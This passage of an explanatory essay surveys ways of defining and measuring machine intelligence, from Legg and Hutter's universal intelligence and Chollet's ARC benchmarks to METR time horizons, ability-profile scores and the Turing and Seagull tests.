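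Judging intelligence by the equal average would also imply, absurdly, that a person learns no better than someone who tosses a coin for every answer. LeCun would not accept this, so he cannot take the theorems to show that no learner is better than another overall. The theorems also do not rule out a machine that beats people at every problem the world contains.

LeCun summarises the theorems as showing that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. That is a different claim from the equality of averages, and the counting argument supports it better. The number may be small compared with all possible tasks and still include nearly everything people care about. According to The Decoder, Hassabis grants that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from. Both men therefore accept that learners need assumptions about the world.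 They disagree about whether a system whose assumptions fit the whole physical world should be called specialised.

Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy, but this is a different argument. They argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so one that concentrates on a finite set should do better. This assumes that each task needs its own share of the energy, but tasks often overlap. Someone who learns to count can use the skill for trading, cooking and keeping time, and the thousandth use takes little extra energy. How much a general system loses to specialists depends on how much the tasks have in common, which the theorem does not address.

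### Universal computers with limited time and memory

Hassabis bases his case for generality on the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a universal Turing machine can run any program that any computer can run. He wrote that the architecture of a general system can, in theory, learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He described human brains and today's large AI models as "approximate Turing Machines".

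A person with a pencil, enough paper and a list of instructions can carry out any computer program one step at a time. So no computation is impossible for people in principle, the way reading is impossible for a snail.

In practice, limits on time and memory rule out almost all of them. Kelly had already made this objection in 2017, writing on The Technium that all thinking is equivalent "if you ignore time", and that in the real world time is often a matter of life or death. A person who completes one step a second without stopping completes about 32 million steps in a year. A processor that performs a billion steps a second does more than 30 years of this work in one second. In chess, if a player has about 30 legal moves in each position, looking six moves ahead (three by each side) means considering about 729 million positions, which would take 23 years at one a second.

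Goldfeder and colleagues make the same objection and add that the brain's approximate universality is "far from an obvious fact". Even if the brain is approximately universal, that does not distinguish intelligent systems from unintelligent ones, since a cheap laptop with no useful software is also an approximate universal computer, and nobody would call it generally intelligent.

Hassabis may mean *learning* anything computable, which a bare laptop cannot do, but a very stupid program can do that too, given unlimited time and data. It works through every possible program, from the shortest up, and keeps those that fit the data so far. It alternates between them so that one that never stops does not block the rest. But there are about 2.5 × 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits, and trying each one once, at a billion a second, would take about 80 trillion years, thousands of times the age of the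 universe.

A clever learner and a hopeless one differ in how much time, memory and data they need, and the phrase "given enough time" leaves out that difference, which is a matter of degree. François Chollet, an AI researcher, bases his definition of intelligence on it. Under his definition, a system is more intelligent if it acquires new skills more efficiently.

Hassabis's examples are better evidence for human generality than his appeal to Turing machines. Our ancestors did not survive by solving differential equations or writing software, yet many people learn to do both within a few years. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people adapt very well only within the range of tasks they evolved to do. But if that range includes software and aircraft design, it is very wide. People are general compared with squirrels, though specialised compared with an imaginary learner of every computable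 rule. If general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, people have a great deal of it, and a machine could have more.

### Kelly's corner and superhuman adaptable intelligence

Kelly denies that any mind could be general-purpose in a deeper sense. On The Technium, he writes that human intelligence "will be stuck in the corner somewhere" in the space of all possible minds, not in the middle with specialised minds around it. He compares this to our world's position at the edge of a galaxy. Evolution shaped human intelligence to help one species survive on one planet.

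This is a metaphor, since nobody has a map of the space. Suppose that minds differ in 100 independent abilities, and call a mind central if it avoids the top and bottom 5 per cent on every one. Only about one mind in 38,000 would be central. Nearly every mind would be near an edge on at least one ability, so being near an edge would not make the human mind unusually specialised. The claim that the human mind is in a corner, with extreme values on every ability, is much stronger, and it does not fit Kelly's description of minds as mixtures of strong and weak abilities, many of which are presumably middling.

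Goldfeder and colleagues conclude from human specialisation that the field should give up AGI as its goal and aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important that we can do, and can also fill gaps in our abilities. They sort definitions of advanced AI by whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only to learn them, and by how many tasks count, from anything at all to only the important things that people can do.

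They also require a definition of AGI to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and they argue that the popular ones fail. Hassabis has described AGI as a system that can do nearly any cognitive task people can. They call this inconsistent because a definition centred on people and cognitive tasks is not general. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. They say nobody can assess this because the list of tasks keeps growing.

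Their objection to Hassabis's definition is mostly about the word "general". Renaming the target "human-range AI" would not change what a system has to do to reach it. They anticipate this reply and answer that semantics matters a great deal when it defines the goal of an entire field, because a researcher who believes people are general may aim only to imitate people. This is a fair warning about the name, but not evidence that the target is incoherent.

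Replacing performance with learning has a larger effect. A machine could count as a superhuman adaptable intelligence when it is first switched on and is worse than people at nearly everything, because the definition depends on what it can learn. As written, the definition might even include a machine that forgot each skill when it learned the next. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, by contrast, requires a machine to already outperform us in virtually all domains of interest.

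The proposal also has some trouble with its own third test. Goldfeder and colleagues say that definitions based on learning come with a clear metric, the speed of adaptation to new tasks. But suppose one machine masters a task from ten examples after a day of computing, while another needs a thousand examples but only a minute. Which adapts faster depends on whether examples or time is scarcer. An assessor must also choose which tasks are important and how much each one matters, which raises the same problem as weighting abilities.

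According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, the paper also recommends systems that learn from unlabelled data and build models of how the world behaves, and it criticises the field's reliance on systems like GPT. Those recommendations need separate evidence, because the paper's definition would also apply to a language model that learned quickly enough.

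### Universal intelligence as a single scale

Legg and Hutter took the opposite approach in 2007. Instead of restricting the tasks to those that matter to people, they included every environment that a computer could generate. In their framework, an agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

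where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set *E*. The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, defined as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, defined as a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history.
- *E* is the set of all computable environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1.
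- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the resulting score.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because *E* is infinite, so equal weights above zero would add up to an infinite total. They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Suppose people taking an intelligence test have to give the next number after 2, 4, 6 and 8. Nearly everyone answers 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for *k* = 5. We regard 10 as the intelligent answer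 because it comes from a simpler rule.

The limit on total reward deals with another choice of weights, between early and late success. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another spends 80 cycles exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 every cycle. The first agent is ahead after 100 cycles, with 90 to the second's 36, but behind after 1,000, with 900 to the second's 936. Legg and Hutter let each environment determine how much reward is available at each stage, as long as the total is at most 1, rather than deciding themselves how patient an intelligent agent should be.

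The measure is a single scale defined without reference to people. An agent's score doesn't depend on how other agents perform, unlike an IQ score, which is relative to a reference group. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it fails in nearly every environment except chess. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards scores higher. Legg and Hutter say that Garry Kasparov would still play well if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless without help from its engineers.

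Legg and Hutter are much less sure where people would rank. Much of the human brain processes information from human sense organs, so they wonder whether people might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms. On this point they are closer to LeCun than to Hassabis. But Goldfeder and colleagues overstate how far Legg and Hutter agree with them when they report that the pair call human intelligence "far too limited". In the original, those words describe the view that a machine is intelligent only if it displays the properties we associate with human intelligence.

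Goldfeder and colleagues also reject the definition as infeasible, because no finite system could have strong ability in every computable environment. But Legg and Hutter do not require this. They define a quantity that an agent can have more or less of, like height, which we can measure without expecting anyone to be infinitely tall. Goldfeder and colleagues also object that the definition rewards ability over adaptability. But the agent does not know in advance which environment it is in, so it has to learn as it goes to score well.

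### The choice of reference machine

The scale's main weakness is the reference machine. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024.

| | 3 bits | 5 bits | 10 bits | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A's expected reward | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.119 |
| Agent B's expected reward | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.092 |

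Agent A ranks higher even though B does far better in two of the three environments. Now suppose that another reference machine has a short command for something in the second environment but none for something in the first, so the two environments swap complexities. A's score falls to about 0.053 and B's rises to about 0.129, so B now ranks higher, although neither agent's behavior has changed.

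Legg and Hutter point out that changing the reference machine can lengthen the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. An extra 100 bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of something whose shortest program has a million bits, but they can divide an environment's weight by 2^100, or about 10^30. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change how agents rank. They suggest using only simple reference machines and expect the choice to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, but say that no elegant solution exists yet.

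Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of weights can matter. They studied AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. AIXI starts with a degree of belief in each computable environment equal to that environment's weight, and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter constructed sets of weights, which they call dogmatic priors, that make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, however foolish.

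The construction adds a threat by giving a large weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward again once it disobeys. Suppose that this environment has ten times the weight of all the normal ones together. If AIXI disobeys, it expects nothing from the threatening environment and at most 1 from the normal ones, for an average of at most 1/11, or about 0.09. If following the policy brings more than 0.1, AIXI obeys, so it never learns that disobeying would not have ended its rewards.

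A badly chosen reference machine does less harm to a program that only predicts what comes next than to an agent that acts. Each prediction is tested against the outcome, so the bad choice causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent chooses what it observes, so bad initial beliefs can stop it from ever collecting the evidence against them.

With different weights, AIXI can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective", a notable concession because Hutter helped invent it. The proof uses deliberately perverse weights that nobody would propose for a real test. But excluding them on principle requires an account of which reference machines are natural, and researchers have not agreed on one.

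Leike and Hutter also prove that no policy dominates another across all computable environments, because whatever an agent does, some environment rewards that behaviour and punishes the alternatives. If the list of abilities includes success in every computable environment, no mind dominates any other, so a physicist does not dominate even a thermostat. Dominance is useful for comparing minds only if we restrict the list to environments that matter.

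The preference for simplicity can also be disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to motivate their measure. Favouring simple explanations works well in simple worlds, so the weights include an assumption about what the world is like. The measure also gives little weight to the activities people usually have in mind when they ask whether a machine is smarter than we are. If the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits, playing perfectly rather than hopelessly raises an agent's score by less than 10^−301. Medicine and politics would presumably need much longer descriptions.

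### Turning the measure into a test

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Finding the shortest program that describes something would require running every shorter program to see what it produces, but some programs never stop, and no general method can identify which ones. Legg and Hutter regard this as a problem for testing, not for the definition. Randomness can likewise be defined even though we cannot check a sequence of numbers for every possible pattern.

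Legg and Hutter suggest replacing *K* with a computable measure that also counts running time, then testing agents on a large sample of environments. The C-Test, which the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo developed earlier, works in a similar way for letter puzzles. One puzzle is to find the letter that follows a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because the puzzle interleaves two sequences, a, z, y, x and a, c, e, g. Its complexity is 12, compared with 9 for the simpler sequence a, d, g, j. Legg and Hutter call people's results on the test intuitively reasonable. But the test only involves finding patterns in fixed sequences, and they wanted one in which the agent's actions affect what happens next.

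The results of an interactive test could be hard to interpret. Suppose testers put a group of people and the simple program with a table of past rewards through the same series of small environments, where rewards are the only guide to the goal, and the program's average score is about the same as the people's.

Few people would conclude that the program is as intelligent as a person. The result may be correct by the measure's own standard. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might be unremarkable across simple computable environments, and if so, universal intelligence is a poor guide to what most people mean by "smarter than humans". Alternatively, a small sample of simple environments may not reveal the difference between the program and a person, because a table of past rewards is enough to do well in them. People's advantages include language, knowledge of how objects and other people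 behave, and plans that last for years, none of which is much use in a small abstract world. A test could give these advantages more weight by using tasks that resemble human life, but its results would then depend on which parts the testers chose.

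## Measures that use human performance as the yardstick

Unlike Legg and Hutter, François Chollet defined his measure of intelligence with reference to people. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that any measure needs a stated range of tasks, and that tasks relevant to people are the only range researchers can meaningfully assess at present.

### Chollet's case for a human reference

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a good general ability to learn. Chollet points out that the same inference fails for machines, because developers can give a machine skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. He imagines a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a suitable action, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough stored situations, the program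 would play the game very well but be unable to do anything else.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill, over a stated range of tasks. The definition also accounts for how much the tasks differ from anything the system has met before. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill at an unfamiliar game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10,000. The faster learner is more intelligent with respect to that game. Judging general intelligence requires many tasks and a weight for skill at each one. Chollet's formal version includes a function that supplies these weights, and he calls the choice of one range of tasks over another "entirely subjective". He states the weights openly and bases them on human concerns, but he has not found weights that everyone must accept.

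Chollet supports this with a comparison to physical fitness. If researchers tested people on running, swimming and throwing, the scores would correlate and produce a general factor. Yet the fittest person alive could not survive on Venus or in most of the ocean. He thinks that minds, like bodies, are far more adaptable than their evolutionary history required but still specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a program that goes to the farthest remaining point each time.

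This is a good argument for stating the range of tasks, but people also care about tasks they can't do, and intelligence tests leave those out. For example, people would like to know next month's weather, and they could check a machine's forecasts even though no person can produce good ones. Chollet sees no reason to think that human efficiency is an upper limit, and he allows that machines could have a broader range than ours. His definition still applies above human level, though a test made only of tasks that people can do may not.

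A fair comparison also requires people and machines to start with similar knowledge. Chollet uses Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology that people are born with assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He wants tests to rely only on these assumptions, and says that systems with more built-in knowledge should not take the tests. Large language models begin with far more, so a strict reading of the 2019 paper would exclude them.

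### ARC-AGI-3 and its human baseline

Chollet's paper introduced a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published by the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, describes the latest version, a set of small games played on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys and click on cells, but gets no instructions and has to work out even the goal by acting and watching what changes. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

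Ten members of the public try each game, and the Foundation keeps it only if at least two of them complete every level on their first encounter. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the testers who finished it (the higher of the two middle counts if an even number finished). If the baseline is *h* actions and a machine takes *a*, the machine's score for the level is (*h*/*a*)². A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. The Foundation gives a little extra credit for beating the baseline on a level, but caps the total at 100 per cent.

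Counting actions penalises a system that tries everything until something works. But *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that computation inside the machine is not counted. A system can calculate for an hour between moves without losing a point, and its training does not count against it either. The score therefore covers only the part of Chollet's definition that concerns how much experience a system needs *within* the game.

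The Foundation has reason to worry that models gain experience with its puzzles before they are tested. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier version of the benchmark, the model used the correct colour code for ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The Foundation concluded that the training data probably contained a lot of ARC material. For ARC-AGI-3, it published 25 easier games as a demonstration and kept 110 others private, which it deliberately gave different mechanics.

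The Foundation states that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but under the scoring rule an ordinary person would almost certainly score well below 100 per cent. A tester who finishes every level but takes one and a half times the baseline number of actions would score 44 per cent, and one who gets stuck scores nothing for the remaining levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games, though OpenAI has an interest in a low figure.

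### What "the model's score" includes

When the Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score was 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 per cent, according to the Foundation's report *Claude Opus 5*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two September scores for Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can remember.

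OpenAI had looked into this in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

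ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that each model's developer designed for it.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
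| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra, with the adapter and no reasoning effort, beats its own best Standard score by 34 points. The article also corrects a widely shared comparison, which appeared in TNW's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent, because those scores came from different harnesses.

A model cannot play without software that shows it the grid and carries some information from one turn to the next. Each score therefore reflects both the model and the kind of memory it was given. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, but the adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers remembered what they had been thinking. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should need only the Standard harness, but a person who forgot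 every thought after each move, apart from a few notes, would probably do badly too.

A harness can also raise scores by supplying hints. One built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0 on another. The Foundation attributes that gain to human work on particular games. Astra's adapter raised the score across 55 private games, so hints about a few of them cannot explain the improvement.

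With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the games. By this measure of learning from little experience, Astra is now ahead of a typical successful tester. Even its 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness is probably more than the average tester would score, since OpenAI estimates that the private games are harder than the public ones.

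The ranking is different for cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while ARC Prize paid testers roughly $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. Efficiency therefore depends on which resource is counted. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) also reports that AI systems with about the same accuracy on ARC puzzles can differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

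ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related worry that such tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. These tests also measure learning only within a single episode. *Continual-ARC* (2026) proposes giving a system a long stream of puzzles, then freezing it and testing it on new versions of those puzzles and on 100 others it has not seen. This would show whether the system retains what it learns and whether that learning helps it solve other puzzles.

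### How a time horizon works

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, use people to measure the tasks instead. They work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their method has four steps:

1. People with relevant expertise do a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks.
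3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the time at which it crosses 80 per cent.

A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself may finish them in minutes.

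One can write the curve as *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* is the steepness. Suppose Model A has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a steepness of 1, which gives it an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. Model B has a 50% horizon of 90 minutes and a steepness of 2, which gives it an 80% horizon of 45 minutes. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on the success rate chosen. Someone who can easily check the work and try again might prefer A, while someone who has to rely on the first attempt would prefer B on the shorter tasks. If the curve held that far, A's 99% horizon would be just over a minute.

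METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and its regularly updated page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* give these 50% horizons:

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

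The longest horizons are the least certain. METR regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and described its June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. A correction to its statistical model in March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. The GPT-5 figure in the table predates that correction.

### Exponential growth

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. From GPT-4 to GPT-5 it rose by a factor of about 61 in 29 months, doubling about every five months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months.

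Kelly (2017) listed five assumptions behind forecasts of superhuman AI for which he saw no evidence, and these figures bear on one of them, that AI is getting smarter at an exponential rate. An essay on the site Berfrois makes the same objection more fully. Its author asked AI researchers whether performance was improving exponentially, and they could point only to inputs, such as processors and data. The essay adds that scores on tasks like speech recognition were levelling off as errors approached zero, and that "we have no ruler to measure the continuum of intelligence".

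Scores that stop at 100 per cent cannot grow exponentially for long. Time horizons, measured in minutes of human work, have no such ceiling, and they have a true zero, so one can meaningfully double. Kelly's objection was reasonable in 2017, when nobody had calculated time horizons, but at least one measured output of AI systems has since grown exponentially for years.

However, the growth is exponential only when the horizon is measured in minutes. If METR reported the number of doublings instead, the same progress would be roughly a straight line, like the recent rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The time horizon is therefore a counterexample to the claim that no measured output grows exponentially, but it does not show that intelligence grows exponentially, because intelligence still has no unit of measurement.

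### Whether human time measures difficulty

The time a person needs is a poor guide to difficulty for a machine when the two work in different ways. A person takes minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers by hand, while a calculator does it at once. Machines can also fail at tasks that people finish quickly. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks but scored 0.50 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, whose games took successful testers a median of 8.1 minutes. Part of that failure came from the harness, but a horizon measured on software tasks evidently does not carry over to every other kind of task.

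Measuring tasks by human time also mixes difficulty with length. Filling in a thousand one-minute forms takes nearly 17 hours, though no form is harder than another. A worker who makes a mistake on one form in a thousand, on average, would complete the batch without error only about 37 per cent of the time. Longer tasks therefore require more reliability, even when they don't require more insight. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools.

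The result also depends on whom METR times. A programmer who knows the code may fix a problem in ten minutes that would take an equally able newcomer an hour. If METR had timed people who needed three times as long for every task, every horizon would triple. The doubling time would stay the same, however, so the choice of people affects the trend less than it affects any one model's horizon.

Within software, human time is still a useful measure because models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. METR has to keep checking this pattern as models and tasks change, since it is only an observed regularity, and a machine could find ten-hour tasks easy and ten-minute ones hard.

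### Profiles of abilities

A time horizon is a single number based on one family of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) covers more abilities and defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading hierarchical model of human intelligence. Each ability contributes up to 10 points, and a total of 100 would mean AGI.

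| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's scores in individual areas are more informative than its total. The model matched a well-educated adult in mathematics but scored zero on storing new memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding the scores lets strength in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero.

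The total also depends on which abilities are on the list. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six of the 16 broad human abilities on a standard list, including smell, touch and bodily movement. If those three had counted equally with the others and GPT-5 had scored zero on them, its total would have fallen from 57 to 44 per cent. Leaving them out is sensible for software without a body, but a general machine that works in kitchens and hospitals would need some of them.

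Google DeepMind published its own framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. It lists ten abilities, including attention, learning, metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of people, then locating each system within the range of human results. A system might do better than 90 per cent of people at reasoning but better than only 5 per cent at learning. Shane Legg, who in 2007 wanted a measure that did not depend on human abilities, co-wrote the paper. The framework is more a plan for tests than a set of results, and Google launched a competition for outside researchers to build the tests.

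In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and colleagues rate the tasks instead of the test-takers. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing increasing levels of demand for one ability or kind of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning or knowledge of natural science. In the version that *Scales++* (2025) describes, the language model GPT-4o reads each task and rates it from 0 to 5 on every rubric. A question about drug doses might get 4 for scientific knowledge, 3 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds.

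Researchers can then see how a model's success falls as each demand rises, much as METR does with human time, and summarise the results as an ability profile. They can predict whether the model will succeed at a new task by comparing the task's demands with this profile. This makes the method testable in a way that a single total is not, because a profile that predicts badly must be leaving something out. The method also shows what a benchmark measures. For example, a supposed reasoning test might turn out to demand mostly knowledge.

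### Above the human level

Human performance is most useful as a yardstick while machines are still below it. The measures differ in what happens once a machine surpasses it.

| Measure | Reference | Above the reference |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Median actions of testers who finished | Total stops at 100% |
| Time horizon | Time that skilled people need | Continues while people can do and time the tasks |
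| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score | A well-educated adult | Stops at 100% |
| Google DeepMind's framework | A representative sample of people | Shows who was beaten, but a rank cannot show by how much |
| Demand scales | Written descriptions of difficulty | Continues if harder tasks and reliable ratings exist |

A score capped at human performance hides differences between superhuman machines. On ARC-AGI-3, a machine that matches the human baseline on every level and one that needs half as many actions both score 100 per cent. Their action counts still distinguish them, but only up to a point, because no machine can complete a level in fewer actions than the shortest possible solution.

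Time horizons stop working as a measure more gradually. METR can pay experts to spend a day on a task, but timing enough people on tasks that take a year would be slow and very expensive. For a mathematical problem that nobody has solved, there is no human completion time to measure. Researchers could ask experts to estimate how long such a problem would take, but the horizon would then depend on guesses instead of measured times.

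Demand scales avoid this because nobody has to take the test. Zhou and colleagues intend them not to saturate, so researchers can add harder levels as machines improve. But someone has to describe what each harder level requires, and a person or a model has to rate tasks against that description. If a task involves reasoning that neither can follow, the rating may be wrong without anyone noticing. The levels are also only ordinal unless researchers can show that the steps between them are equal.

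Researchers can measure success on some tasks directly, without reference to human performance. They can score a temperature forecast by its distance from the actual temperature, and test a proof with an automatic checker. This lets them compare two machines that are both far better than any person, one task at a time.

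## Imitating a human as the test of intelligence

Benchmarks and time horizons measure machines against people, but a machine can do well on them without resembling us. An older test uses people as the model. To pass it, a machine must converse so much like a person that a questioner cannot tell the difference.

### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too unclear to discuss. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced it with a question about a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to pass for the woman, while she tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In most later versions, called the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine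 from a human.

Typed answers hide the players' looks and voices, so a machine is not at a disadvantage for lacking a body. The questions can cover almost any subject. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player declines to write a sonnet, then takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 100 too low. A machine that gave the right answer at once would reveal that it was not human.

Turing saw that the imitation game was unfair to machines. A man who tried to pass for a machine would fail because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate. Similarly, a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble us if a machine could play the game well anyway. On this view, passing is sufficient for thinking but not necessary.

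Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. This was a forecast, although people often treat it as a pass mark.

### The Seagull Test

The cognitive scientist Robert French accepted that any machine that passed the Turing test would be intelligent, but he argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that the test detects only human intelligence. In his parable, two philosophers try to define flight on a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Moving through the air is not enough, because a thrown pebble does that. Staying up is not enough either, because balloons do that without flying, and penguins have wings and feathers but cannot fly.

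The philosophers give up on defining flight and agree on a test. They will watch a seagull and an inventor's machine on two radar screens and run any experiment they like. If they can never tell which is which, they will say the machine flies. Bullets and soap bubbles rightly fail this Seagull Test, but so do helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds. The philosophers admit that failing the test proves nothing. French concludes that they have a test for flying like a Nordic seagull, and that Turing's game is likewise a test for thinking like a human.

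The parable is persuasive because we already know that jets fly. We can have similar independent evidence of what machines can do. For example, a system that proves an open conjecture has shown mathematical ability, whether or not it can chat like a student.

French also objects that the test does not allow for degrees of intelligence. He treats intelligence as a continuum, rising from spiders through sparrows, dogs, monkeys and eight-year-old children to adults. He therefore accepts something close to a single scale but denies that resemblance to people is the way to measure it.

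### Questions that depend on a human life

French predicted that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass the test. His argument relies on "subcognitive" questions, which reveal the unconscious associations people build up over a lifetime. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog". An interrogator could time a group of people on many such pairs the day before the test, give both players the same task, and choose the player whose times were closer to the group's as the human.

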